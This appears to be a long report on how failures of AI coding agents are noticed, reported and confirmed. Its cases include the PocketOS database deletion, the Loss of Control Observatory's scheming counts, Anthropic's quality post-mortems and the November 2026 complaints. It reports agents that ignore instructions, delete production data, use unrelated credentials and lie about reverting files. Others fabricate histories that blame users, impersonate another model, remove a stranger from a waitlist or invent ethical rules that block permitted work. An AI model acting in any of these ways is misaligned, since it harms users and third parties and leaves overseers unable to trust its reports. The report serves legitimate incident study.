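Saw_Moe, a user of Google's developer forum, received a similar admission. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes the agent as writing that it had meant to delete one conflicting folder but ran a command that deleted the web app's entire directory. The command had been running for more than 16 minutes. The agent added that the command "went rogue", which doesn't explain the error, but the user could tell from its list of missing folders what to restore.

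An agent's false report can make a failure harder for a customer to notice. On 30 September 2025 a user described a session in which he had told Claude Code, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user pointed this out, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes, but the changes were still there. A user who believes a file is back to normal will look for the fault elsewhere. This user reported losing several hours to the agent's mistakes, which also included crashing the live system with an incompatible library.

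Al Hasan and Biswas describe a worse example, in which an agent rewrote part of a data-collection program against instructions. When the new code crashed, the agent produced a false history of changes to the project that explained the crash. It later admitted that it had tried to blame the user. That admission is no better evidence of motive than the false history was, but the user had to disprove the false explanation before he could look for the real one. Replit's agent did something similar when it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

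Whether an agent reports a failure promptly or misreports it probably depends partly on what the harness has put into the conversation. In the file deletion, the agent could give exact counts, so it had presumably seen output that showed the damage and only had to repeat it to give a truthful summary. In the Azure case, the tool results showed that the database existed but did not show the failure, so a report of success was accurate but incomplete.

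This can't be the whole explanation. In the case of the configuration file, a single command would have shown that the edits were still in place, but the agent misreported the result of that comparison. In one session Tang and colleagues examined, a user asked for a full, item-by-item check that a feature worked, and the agent answered that it had run one and that all ten tasks were complete. The user's next message contained a database error. Asking for a check therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable report, and customers would do better to run the test or comparison themselves, outside the conversation.

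Even an honest message helps only if somebody reads it, which is less certain when the agent works unattended for hours.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Both studies contain only failures that somebody noticed, but they miss different kinds of failure. A failure appears in the GitHub collection only if a user notices it, blames the agent and files a public issue. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers overrepresent severe and observable failures, and that companies which deal with problems internally are probably underrepresented. A failure appears in the session logs only if the user notices it before the conversation ends and objects in writing. The Azure user's oversized database would not have counted even if the user had published every session, because the complaint came six months after the conversation in which the agent created it. Tang and colleagues also point out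 that a developer who fixes a small error by hand without mentioning it leaves no trace in their data.

This affects the figures on self-reports most. The 22.58% of episodes that include an inaccurate report are only those in which users caught the inaccuracy. A false report that convinced the user would have passed as a success. The published cases also can't establish whether agents usually admit their mistakes, because honest admissions such as the one to Craig are easy to notice and make good news stories, whereas a false report becomes known only after someone realizes it is false.

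Some of the missing failures may be among the episodes that Tang and colleagues discarded. Their second pass removed 13,778 proposed episodes, and in about 5,300 of these the first pass had flagged a problem with the agent's behaviour although the user had shown no dissatisfaction. Many will have been harmless, such as an extra feature that the user was happy to keep. Others may have been real failures that the user never saw. Telling the two apart would require comparing what the agent reported with the state of the project at the time, which the chat logs don't include.

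## Where complaints go and which ones reach the developer

A customer who has noticed a failure and blamed the agent still has to report it, and the complaint has to reach a company that can change the agent. These two steps account for t(report) and t(arrive) in the detection window. Many complaints never reach such a company, often because they stop at one that had no part in training the model.

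### The routes

Customers often complain first to the agent itself. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, users objected in the conversation, which nobody at the developer normally reads on a standard account. An agent can also lead a customer to believe that it has passed a message on. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user who submitted edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. For months, xAI's chatbot, Grok, gave the user ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours for a human review process that either did not exist or that Grok could not reach.

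The other routes lead to people, who receive very different amounts of evidence.

| Route | Does the transcript come with it? | Who reads it | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback command or button in the product | Yes, if the command sends the session; a rating carries none | The company that makes the product | Facts outside the session, such as whether a backup existed |
| Public issue tracker or forum | Only the parts that the customer pastes in | The builder's staff, other users, researchers | Private code and data, which the customer leaves out |
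| Support ticket | Usually just the customer's description | Support staff at the company that bills the customer | The connection with other customers' tickets |
| Cloud reseller | Only if the reseller or the customer kept a log | The reseller's support staff | Often the model developer's chance to hear of it at all |
| Post on X or Reddit | Screenshots, as a rule | Anyone, including executives if the post spreads | The steps before the screenshot |
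| Press | A few quoted lines | The public and the companies' managers | Technical detail, and sometimes which company did what |
| Incident database | No; it holds a summary of news reports | Researchers and policymakers | Whatever the press did not cover |

A complaint sent through a feedback command gives the developer the best evidence because it includes the whole session, which the developer keeps past the usual 30-day limit. But a programmer may need permission from an employer to send its code to another company. A satisfaction rating is easier to send, but the developer can't tell from a low score that a database table is missing.

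People outside the company can read complaints on public trackers, which is how Al Hasan and Biswas could study them. Only about one in thirty of the issues they collected described a safety failure, so an employee who sorts such a tracker has to find the reports of deleted projects among many more feature requests, installation problems and ordinary bugs.

Support staff are responsible for resolving customers' problems, not for finding faults in a model. If a shop owner writes that her customers table has vanished, the employee who answers will try to restore a backup, perhaps offer a refund, and close the ticket. Colleagues may close nine similar tickets that month, treating each as a separate data recovery case. Companies seldom publish how they sort tickets or how often product builders pass them on to the model developer.

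A complaint about a model on Bedrock probably goes to AWS. If AWS does not store that model's sessions, its support engineers have only the customer's description and any logs the customer chose to keep. When the model is Claude, Anthropic then has to hear about the fault from AWS or the customer.

Posts on social media can reach a chief executive within minutes, but they provide weaker evidence. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a public link to a chatbot conversation contains a long stretch of the exchange and nobody can doctor it. But an agent's command-line work usually appears on X as a screenshot, which the poster can crop or fake. Posters can also delete their evidence, as the man who lost 48,000 files did with his Reddit post.

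Incident databases come last, since they draw heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, added 148 entries between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It covers much more than agents. In an earlier roundup, Atherton (2025) lists deepfake scams, disinformation and data leaks, and mentions that some events surfaced late. MIT's tracker uses language models to sort the same entries by type and severity, which helps policymakers compare cases but adds no new ones (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Cyera, which sells data security and profits if customers worry about agents, has its own collection of 188 cases.

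### PocketOS and its three suppliers

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, and it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on Railway, a cloud host. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

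The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. This required an API token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens were not limited to one purpose, so this one could also delete volumes.

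The agent sent a single request, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held both the production data and Railway's backups of it, so PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy.

Railway was the first supplier to hear about the deletion. Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly notified its chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions on X. Crane quotes Cooper's reply: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." (Evals are automated tests.) Cooper in effect conceded that Railway should have prevented the deletion, though he did not say who was to blame. Yet later in the same post, Crane writes that Cooper had not personally responded in public. The reply may have been private, or Crane may have thought it too slight to count.

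More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Both later said the data was back, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Crane does not mention contacting Cursor or Anthropic, and his post includes no reply from either. He criticises Cursor at length and quotes the promise in its documentation of guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. He also blames Railway and the way it stored backups, and leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Cursor and Anthropic may have heard about the case the same way the public did, since the post had more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc.

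Each supplier probably held a different part of the evidence. In Railway's logs, the deletion of the volume would look like an ordinary customer request made with a valid token. Cursor may have had the session, including the search for a token, and Anthropic may have had the calls to its model, filed under Cursor's account. An investigator would need both Railway's logs and the session from Cursor or Anthropic to see that an agent had found a credential by itself and used it for a deletion nobody had requested.

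Crane ends with five demands. Four concern infrastructure hosts: confirmation steps that an agent can't complete alone, tokens limited to one purpose, backups kept elsewhere, and published recovery times. The fifth is that agent makers not rely on written instructions as the only safeguard. He does not ask for any change to the model. But a model developer would want to know why the agent searched an unrelated file for a token, and the search became public through a complaint addressed mainly to Railway and Cursor.

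Even Cursor's engineers would have to read the post closely to find their part in the failure. Crane writes that the agent broke Cursor's rule against destructive operations, but the rule the agent quoted in its "confession" forbids destructive Git commands, such as forcibly overwriting shared code, and does not mention cloud storage. If that was the full rule, Cursor needed to close a gap in its instructions. If a broader rule existed, the model failed to follow it, which is harder to fix.

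Cursor learns of some failures from complaints. According to Crane, a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands.

Press coverage made it less clear which company was responsible for what. 6abc calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", although Cursor and Railway are separate companies. According to both TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, PocketOS gave the agent production-level access. The Foundation writes in one place that the agent deleted production code and in another that it deleted the database.

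Crane's account is the only first-hand one, but he has a stake in it, because a customer who gives an agent credentials bears more of the blame than one whose agent finds them. The versions differ less than they seem to, because although Crane says nobody at PocketOS meant to give the agent production access, someone had left a token that could delete production data where the agent could read it.

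A customer may not know which model is at fault. In one of the posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent running on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so and then posed as Opus for seven hours. A complaint made during that time might well have gone to Anthropic.

### Why customers stay silent

Crane's post exposed him to criticism. He had to tell the public that his clients' bookings from the past three months were gone and that his newest usable backup was three months old. TechSpot began its report with the word "Facepalm" and faulted PocketOS for not keeping the agent in a test environment. Crane also expected readers to object that he should have bought a better model, so he spent several lines explaining that he had used the most expensive one. A founder whose clients had not yet noticed the loss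 might have quietly rebuilt the records from payment histories instead of posting.

Customers without backups have the most to report, but many probably stay silent because complaining would mean admitting that they kept no copy. Customers with good backups can restore their data and have little to complain about.

Contracts prevent some other users from reporting misbehavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that developers inside companies may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts because of confidentiality. A programmer at a bank can't post a screenshot that shows account numbers, and may not be allowed to send the session to the agent's developer either. A customer may also stop discussing an incident once a dispute begins, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post. Employees who use an agent without approval also have a reason not to report its misbehavior.

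Some customers may believe they caused the failure themselves. In another case from X, Claude wrote a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed it, deleted files in the process, and then claimed that the user had given the approval. This user knew the claim was false, but someone who had already given dozens of approvals in a long session might have accepted it and seen nothing to report.

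Programmers evidently tell each other about agent misbehavior that never reaches a supplier or appears in a public tracker. In his blog post *Poll*, the well-known C++ programmer Herb Sutter wrote that he regularly heard from people in different companies and industries about agents that deleted production data, escaped their sandboxes or acted after being told to do nothing. He named no vendor and gave no count. Medicine has long had a similar problem with unreported side effects of drugs.

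### When the harm falls on somebody else

If an agent harms an outsider, the customer has no loss to report. An Australian gym member used a personal agent, OpenClaw, to get into a popular morning class. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the agent secured the place by removing another member from the waiting list without its user's knowledge. It later apologised but could not put the other member back on the list.

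The user got what they wanted. The other member might have noticed only that a name was missing from a list, and would naturally have complained to the gym. The gym might then have traced the change to the user's account and asked about it, and the user would have had to explain that an agent was responsible. Even then, it would not be obvious whom to tell, because OpenClaw is an open-source framework and the people who maintain it may not be the people who trained the model behind it.

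Scott Shambaugh was better placed to complain because an AI agent attacked him in public, so he knew what had happened. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with around 130 million downloads a month. After the project rejected code that the agent had submitted, the agent published a blog post that accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh wrote his own account of the incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the incident the highest score of any they collected. The agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not ask for such an attack.

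Institutions can overlook the harm. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic was running the agent itself, on example tasks on random web pages, and disclosed the incident 83 days later. If a customer's agent had done the same through Bedrock, neither the police nor Anthropic would have had much reason to look.

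Even when someone investigates an incident, it can be hard to identify which company is responsible and should receive the complaint. In late September the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government that agents had apparently tried and failed to hack into Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. According to Associated Press, Transluce found the activity consistent with OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute it to the company, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

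The car-rental firms that depended on PocketOS were also third parties. That Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles and the firms had no record of their bookings. The firms dealt with PocketOS, whose founder spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Cursor and Anthropic could learn of these losses only through him.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

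The Loss of Control Observatory reads complaints that customers post publicly about any company. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches for evidence of "scheming", which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. They built a four-stage system and applied it to posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

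| Stage | What happens | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search finds posts that mention AI together with a word for scheming or alarm, and that include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant and keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images and rates the evidence from 0 to 9 | 895 posts with 5 or more |
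| Incident analysis | Software merges posts about the same event, the researchers check the most widely shared ones, and experiments drop out | 698 incidents |

The paper's abstract overstates the data by calling the 183,420 posts transcripts. The posts passed a deliberately lenient filter, and only about one in 200 scored high enough to count as credible.

Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents have a score of exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A slightly stricter scorer would therefore have produced a much smaller total. To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared nine language models' ratings of 52 posts with those of two experts. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is respectable, but Claude Opus 4.6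 was chosen as the best of the nine models on the same 52 posts, so the figure probably overstates its agreement slightly.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed pre-screening rose 1.7-fold and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. So a general rise in complaints about AI can't explain the whole increase. But neither comparison adjusts for the number of agents at work. Several companies released more capable agents during those months, and if people gave them more jobs, incidents would rise even if each job was as safe as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that users may have become better at documenting what they saw.

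The next counts to attract attention came in August 2026, when Eastern Eye reported that the Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. Headlines called July a record, such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But 300 incidents in July would be a little under ten a day, and the Observatory had already averaged ten a day in the 32 days to 12 March. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which describes the Observatory's chart, notes that the count reached a high in March and then fell for some months. If the Observatory counted in the same way throughout, July looks more like a return to the level of early spring than new growth.

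The Observatory can find failures that a developer's own systems miss. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock or runs an open-weight model, a screenshot on X may be the only evidence that anyone outside the customer's company sees. The Observatory can also compare failures across products, while Google and OpenAI would each see, at best, those of their own agents. The posts describe a Gemini agent that raised its own permissions to write to files, another Gemini agent that was meant only to plan but reportedly started a second agent to make the changes, and OpenAI's Codex writing to disk while in a read-only mode.

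Conventional databases miss most of these incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their study. The OECD's incident monitor lists the Observatory's entire July count as one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), with an AI-generated summary of the news coverage.

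However, the Observatory can't find a failure that nobody has noticed or that the customer has kept private. It covers only X, and most of the people whose posts it recorded in 2026 were software developers using AI at work. It also deliberately excludes many ordinary mistakes. The model is instructed to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors and score them below 5, so an agent that drops the wrong table through confusion should not count. The Azure user's $2,400 bill would probably not have counted either, since nothing in that session looked like deception.

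This distinction is hard to apply in practice. The Observatory counted several database deletions that Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede may be better explained by poor understanding of instructions than by a hidden goal. For a company that wants to know how often its agent damages customers' systems, the Observatory's total therefore includes some relevant failures but omits others, and it comes without the number of sessions needed to calculate a rate.

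No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the Observatory's findings. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list AI developers among those who should invest in this kind of monitoring, and according to The News International, the Observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves. The AI Security Institute, which funds the project and also tests developers' models, could pass cases on to them, but whether it does is not public. A developer could also ask the person who posted a complaint for the transcript, since the paper gives the web address of each post it cites as an example.

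## How a developer turns scattered complaints into a confirmed fault

Once complaints reach the right company, its staff still have to establish that a fault exists and that their product caused it. This wait, t(confirm), is the last in the detection window, and it is short when software can count the failures. On 16 June 2026, at 17:23 UTC, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the error rate reached about 10%. According to *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), an entry on Anthropic's status page, staff had announced an investigation by 17:29 and resolved the incident by 19:32. Poor answers are harder to count because, unlike errors, they look like any other answer. Anthropic has twice taken weeks to find out why Claude was giving more of them.

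Anthropic published a post-mortem of each episode, and the two are the best-documented cases of a developer tracing complaints to a cause. In 2025 the faults were in the servers that ran Claude, and in 2026 they were in the Claude Code product. They lowered the quality of Claude's work, but neither episode involved misaligned conduct by the model. The delays still matter here because a customer cannot tell such faults from misconduct from the outside. In 2026 users complained that Claude ignored instructions and claimed to have finished work it had not done, and they would describe a misbehaving model the same way.

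Anthropic had advantages that an investigator of misconduct might lack. It both developed the model and built the product, the faults affected many users, and each fault began with a dated change that engineers could undo. When an agent deletes a database once in many thousands of sessions, engineers have no such date to work from. But a customer who loses a database complains more loudly than one who gets mediocre code.

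### The usual level of complaint

A company with millions of users receives complaints every day, even when nothing is wrong. Suppose it receives 400 a day on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a day's count from the average) of 20, which is roughly what to expect if users complain independently of one another. A new fault then adds 20 complaints a day. Nobody could detect the fault from one day's count, because about one ordinary day in six is at least 20 complaints above average.

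Over several days the excess grows faster than the random variation. After n days the fault has added 20n complaints, while the standard deviation of the total is only 20√n, so the excess measures √n standard deviations. If staff investigate at three standard deviations, they start after nine days. For a normal count of B complaints a day and a fault that adds e, the wait is

n = 9B / e²

With twice as many users, B rises to 800 and e to 40, and the wait falls to four and a half days. A builder with a tenth of the original users would wait 90 days for the same fault.

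The way staff group complaints can matter more than the number of users. In the table, the same fault adds 20 complaints to the same 400.

| Grouping | Normal complaints a day | Added by the fault | Days to three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total | 400 | 20 | 9 |
| One group that matches the fault's symptom | 16 | 20 | Less than 1 |
| Five groups, with the fault spread evenly across them | 80 in each | 4 in each | 45 |

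Sorting complaints into finer groups helps only if the groups happen to match the fault, and it also produces false alarms. A team that watches 50 groups and investigates any daily count three standard deviations above normal would open a needless investigation about every two weeks.

The example also assumes that the normal number of complaints stays constant, which was not the case in early 2026. According to Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic*, a French news report, Claude's daily users rose from 4 million in January to 11.3 million in early March, or about 1.7% a day if growth was steady over two months. If complaints grew at the same pace from 400 a day, there would be about 300 extra over nine days without any fault, compared with the 180 that the fault adds. Staff would have to divide complaints by usage before comparing them. Clubic also counts seven days with major outages between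 25 March and 6 April, and complaints from angry users on those days would have obscured any slower trend.

### August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. The earliest began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts, and short requests got worse answers there.

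Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a change to how it spread traffic across servers sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic saw complaints jump on the 29th but did not immediately connect them with the change, which its engineers considered routine.

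The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. A few users therefore had a bad experience throughout while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Users could describe these distinctive symptoms, and Anthropic found and reversed the fault on 2 September, eight days after introducing it. The other fault was harder to diagnose. A model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, then choosing among the most likely. A bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's TPU chips sometimes removed the most likely candidates.

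Engineers struggled to reproduce this bug because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result. A workaround that Anthropic added for a related problem in December 2024 had hidden the deeper bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the original cause.

Complaints then helped show how far the bug reached. Anthropic first saw it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It later noticed user reports about Claude Opus 3 that matched the bug, and reversed the change there on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. This ended any harm sooner but left open whether Sonnet 4 had the bug.

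Anthropic normally tests a release on benchmarks and then gives it to a small group of users, but these checks had missed the decline. The evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. Engineers also could not freely read the bad conversations, because internal privacy controls restrict their access to users' sessions, especially those that nobody has sent in as feedback.

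Anthropic had a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began. About three weeks of that time passed before the company opened an investigation, so for most of the period it did not know there was a fault to look for. It finished installing the fix on its own platform and Google Cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon's Bedrock by 18 September, 44 days after the fault began. Bedrock customers had much less exposure in the meantime, with misrouted traffic there peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

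Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

### March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic again confirmed that users had been right to complain. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model itself had not changed, and customers who called it directly through the API were unaffected.

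| Change | In force | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits that ran out early |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

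Anthropic began investigating in early March, far sooner than it had in 2025, but the reports again looked like normal variation at first. Neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like one vague decline.

Anthropic chose the medium effort setting deliberately. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the product. When users complained, it made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. Anthropic knew what it had changed and had heard the complaints, and it spent the 34 days deciding that its own choice was the fault.

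By contrast, the deleted reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it to decide what to do next. Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The program instead cleared it on every later turn, and Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had begun. Each clearing also made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have had in temporary storage. Anthropic believes this drained users' allowances and so led to complaints that had seemed unrelated.

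It took Anthropic over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. An experiment that ran only inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) disputed that description in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a commentary that shares the post-mortem's title. He had 11 such sessions open as he wrote and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. Tests based on the staff's idea of normal use would have missed sessions like his.

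Anthropic found the third change by removing lines from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model, and measuring the effect of each removal. The change was a line that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set now showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the line immediately.

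A 3% drop is hard to see in a small test. If a model passes about 70% of tasks and the drop means three percentage points, each version would need a little over 4,000 independent attempts for the difference to reach three standard deviations. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but a company that makes many small changes would still have to spend some money to run a test of this size on each one. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt and release riskier changes gradually.

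Even after a fix, users may doubt that it has reached them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who said the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better output. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression is weak evidence. The article also quotes a Reddit comment that a drop in quality in automated pipelines goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream", so reports from such customers would arrive late, when the cause is hard to trace.

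### Reproducing a fault without the transcript

Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the 2026 faults because people used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could run. Unlike a feedback report, a reproducible example contains no private session, and a developer can run it repeatedly on old and new versions until the difference shows. It is therefore more useful than a feedback report for customers who use Bedrock or have zero data retention.

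In early April, when users complained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team asked one of them to send a bug report and post its ID. He wanted to see whether there was a fault or the behaviour was "within variance". Several people posted IDs, but another user said he could not share his sessions. That user said a setting Cherny suggested had made a huge difference, but someone who had posted IDs tried it and still got poor results.

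Other complaints in the thread cannot have come from the faults that Anthropic later confirmed. One programmer reported the same decline while using Claude through a different harness, and another while using it through GitHub's Copilot. According to the post-mortem, the three changes affected only Anthropic's own products. Either these users were part of the normal level of complaint and had adopted a popular explanation, or they had met a problem that Anthropic has not described. A developer who groups reports by their wording would not separate these complaints from those the faults caused.

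### The AMD analysis

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chip maker AMD's AI group, did much of this work herself. In early April 2026 she opened an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page that drew on 6,852 of her team's session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, her team had "data mined months of logs" because its engineers thought Claude had become worse at complex work since February.

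The team could make a fair comparison because its work was consistent from month to month and it had a script that caught Claude trying to give up early, dodge responsibility or ask for needless permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the script caught nothing in early March and about ten cases a day afterwards. The logs also showed that Claude went from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. These findings are counts of recorded events, so someone else with the same files could check them.

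Laurenzo's explanation held up less well. She linked the decline to a February change in which Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, and that the analysis could have been misled because the team's stored files lacked the reasoning. Claude had written the report from the logs, and it may have assumed that reasoning it could not see had never happened. A customer can therefore correctly report a problem but misidentify its cause, and a developer who disproves that cause may be tempted to dismiss the problem too.

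According to the report, reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny offered two explanations, a February switch that let the model decide how long to think and the lower effort setting. But by his account the effort setting dates from 3 March, too late to have caused a fall in February. He also defended that setting as a good balance for most users. The thread was active on 6 April, and Anthropic reversed the setting the next day. The post-mortem attributes the reversal to feedback from more customers, without mentioning Laurenzo. It also does not mention the February switch, so the earliest part of her team's complaint has no confirmed explanation.

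InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported closely match the three causes, though the post-mortem does not verify every claim. Most customers could not do an analysis like hers. A Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the report said it was possible only because the team still had logs from before the decline. Claude Code deletes old session files by default, so most users had no earlier logs to compare. Customers who leave also stop sending reports, and AMD's team had meanwhile moved to a competitor, according to Clubic.

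Other outside measurements were harder to interpret. The Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites two security companies. TrustedSec said it had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are nearly the same, and a comparison between models can't show whether one product got worse during March.

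Nolan reports that over those weeks Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some changes for users' benefit, and finally published the three causes. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic denies that it ever deliberately degrades its models, and the technical detail in its post-mortems supports the causes it gives. But nobody outside the company has the server records needed to rule out other causes.

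### The "sabotage" complaints of November 2026

More recent complaints do concern the model's conduct. On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who has worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote on X that Claude tries to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking startup Keeper, published logs that appear to show Claude blocking an engineer who wanted to match users by preferred ethnicity and skin colour, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. Kozloski said that Claude had invented an ethical rule and passed it on to the agents working under it.

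Anthropic's spokesperson Edwin Arbus replied to Schirano within a day, far faster than in either earlier episode. He denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work and called the behaviour overcaution, in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and follows them too strictly. He said Anthropic had seen it in its own work and in Claude Opus 5.5, which was trained without the limits on AI research skills that Anthropic had applied to Claude Fable 5.2. If so, those limits can't be the whole cause.

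The complaints had several possible explanations, and one of them, a hidden restriction by Anthropic, had been true before. In June, Anthropic secretly restricted Claude Fable 5's answers to some questions about language-model research, then withdrew the restriction two days later, on 10 June. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Arbus called the failure to tell users a mistake. He also said that some of the November complaints relied on outdated documents about that model. Schirano cited Claude's admission of "a mistake" as evidence against it, but the software founder Drew Breunig objected that this proves little because chatbots apologise almost whenever a user challenges them.

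Kozloski's logs are better evidence because they record what Claude did as well as what it said afterwards. They still don't show whether Claude followed a rule too rigidly or objected to the task, which would need different fixes. In 2025 Anthropic could reverse a faulty server change within days of finding it, but it can't reverse a model's habit that way without withdrawing the model. For now, Anthropic advises users to have Claude review the rules it has set itself and drop those it no longer needs. A correction is due in future versions, but Arbus gave no date.

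## How long the delay lasts and how much harm builds up

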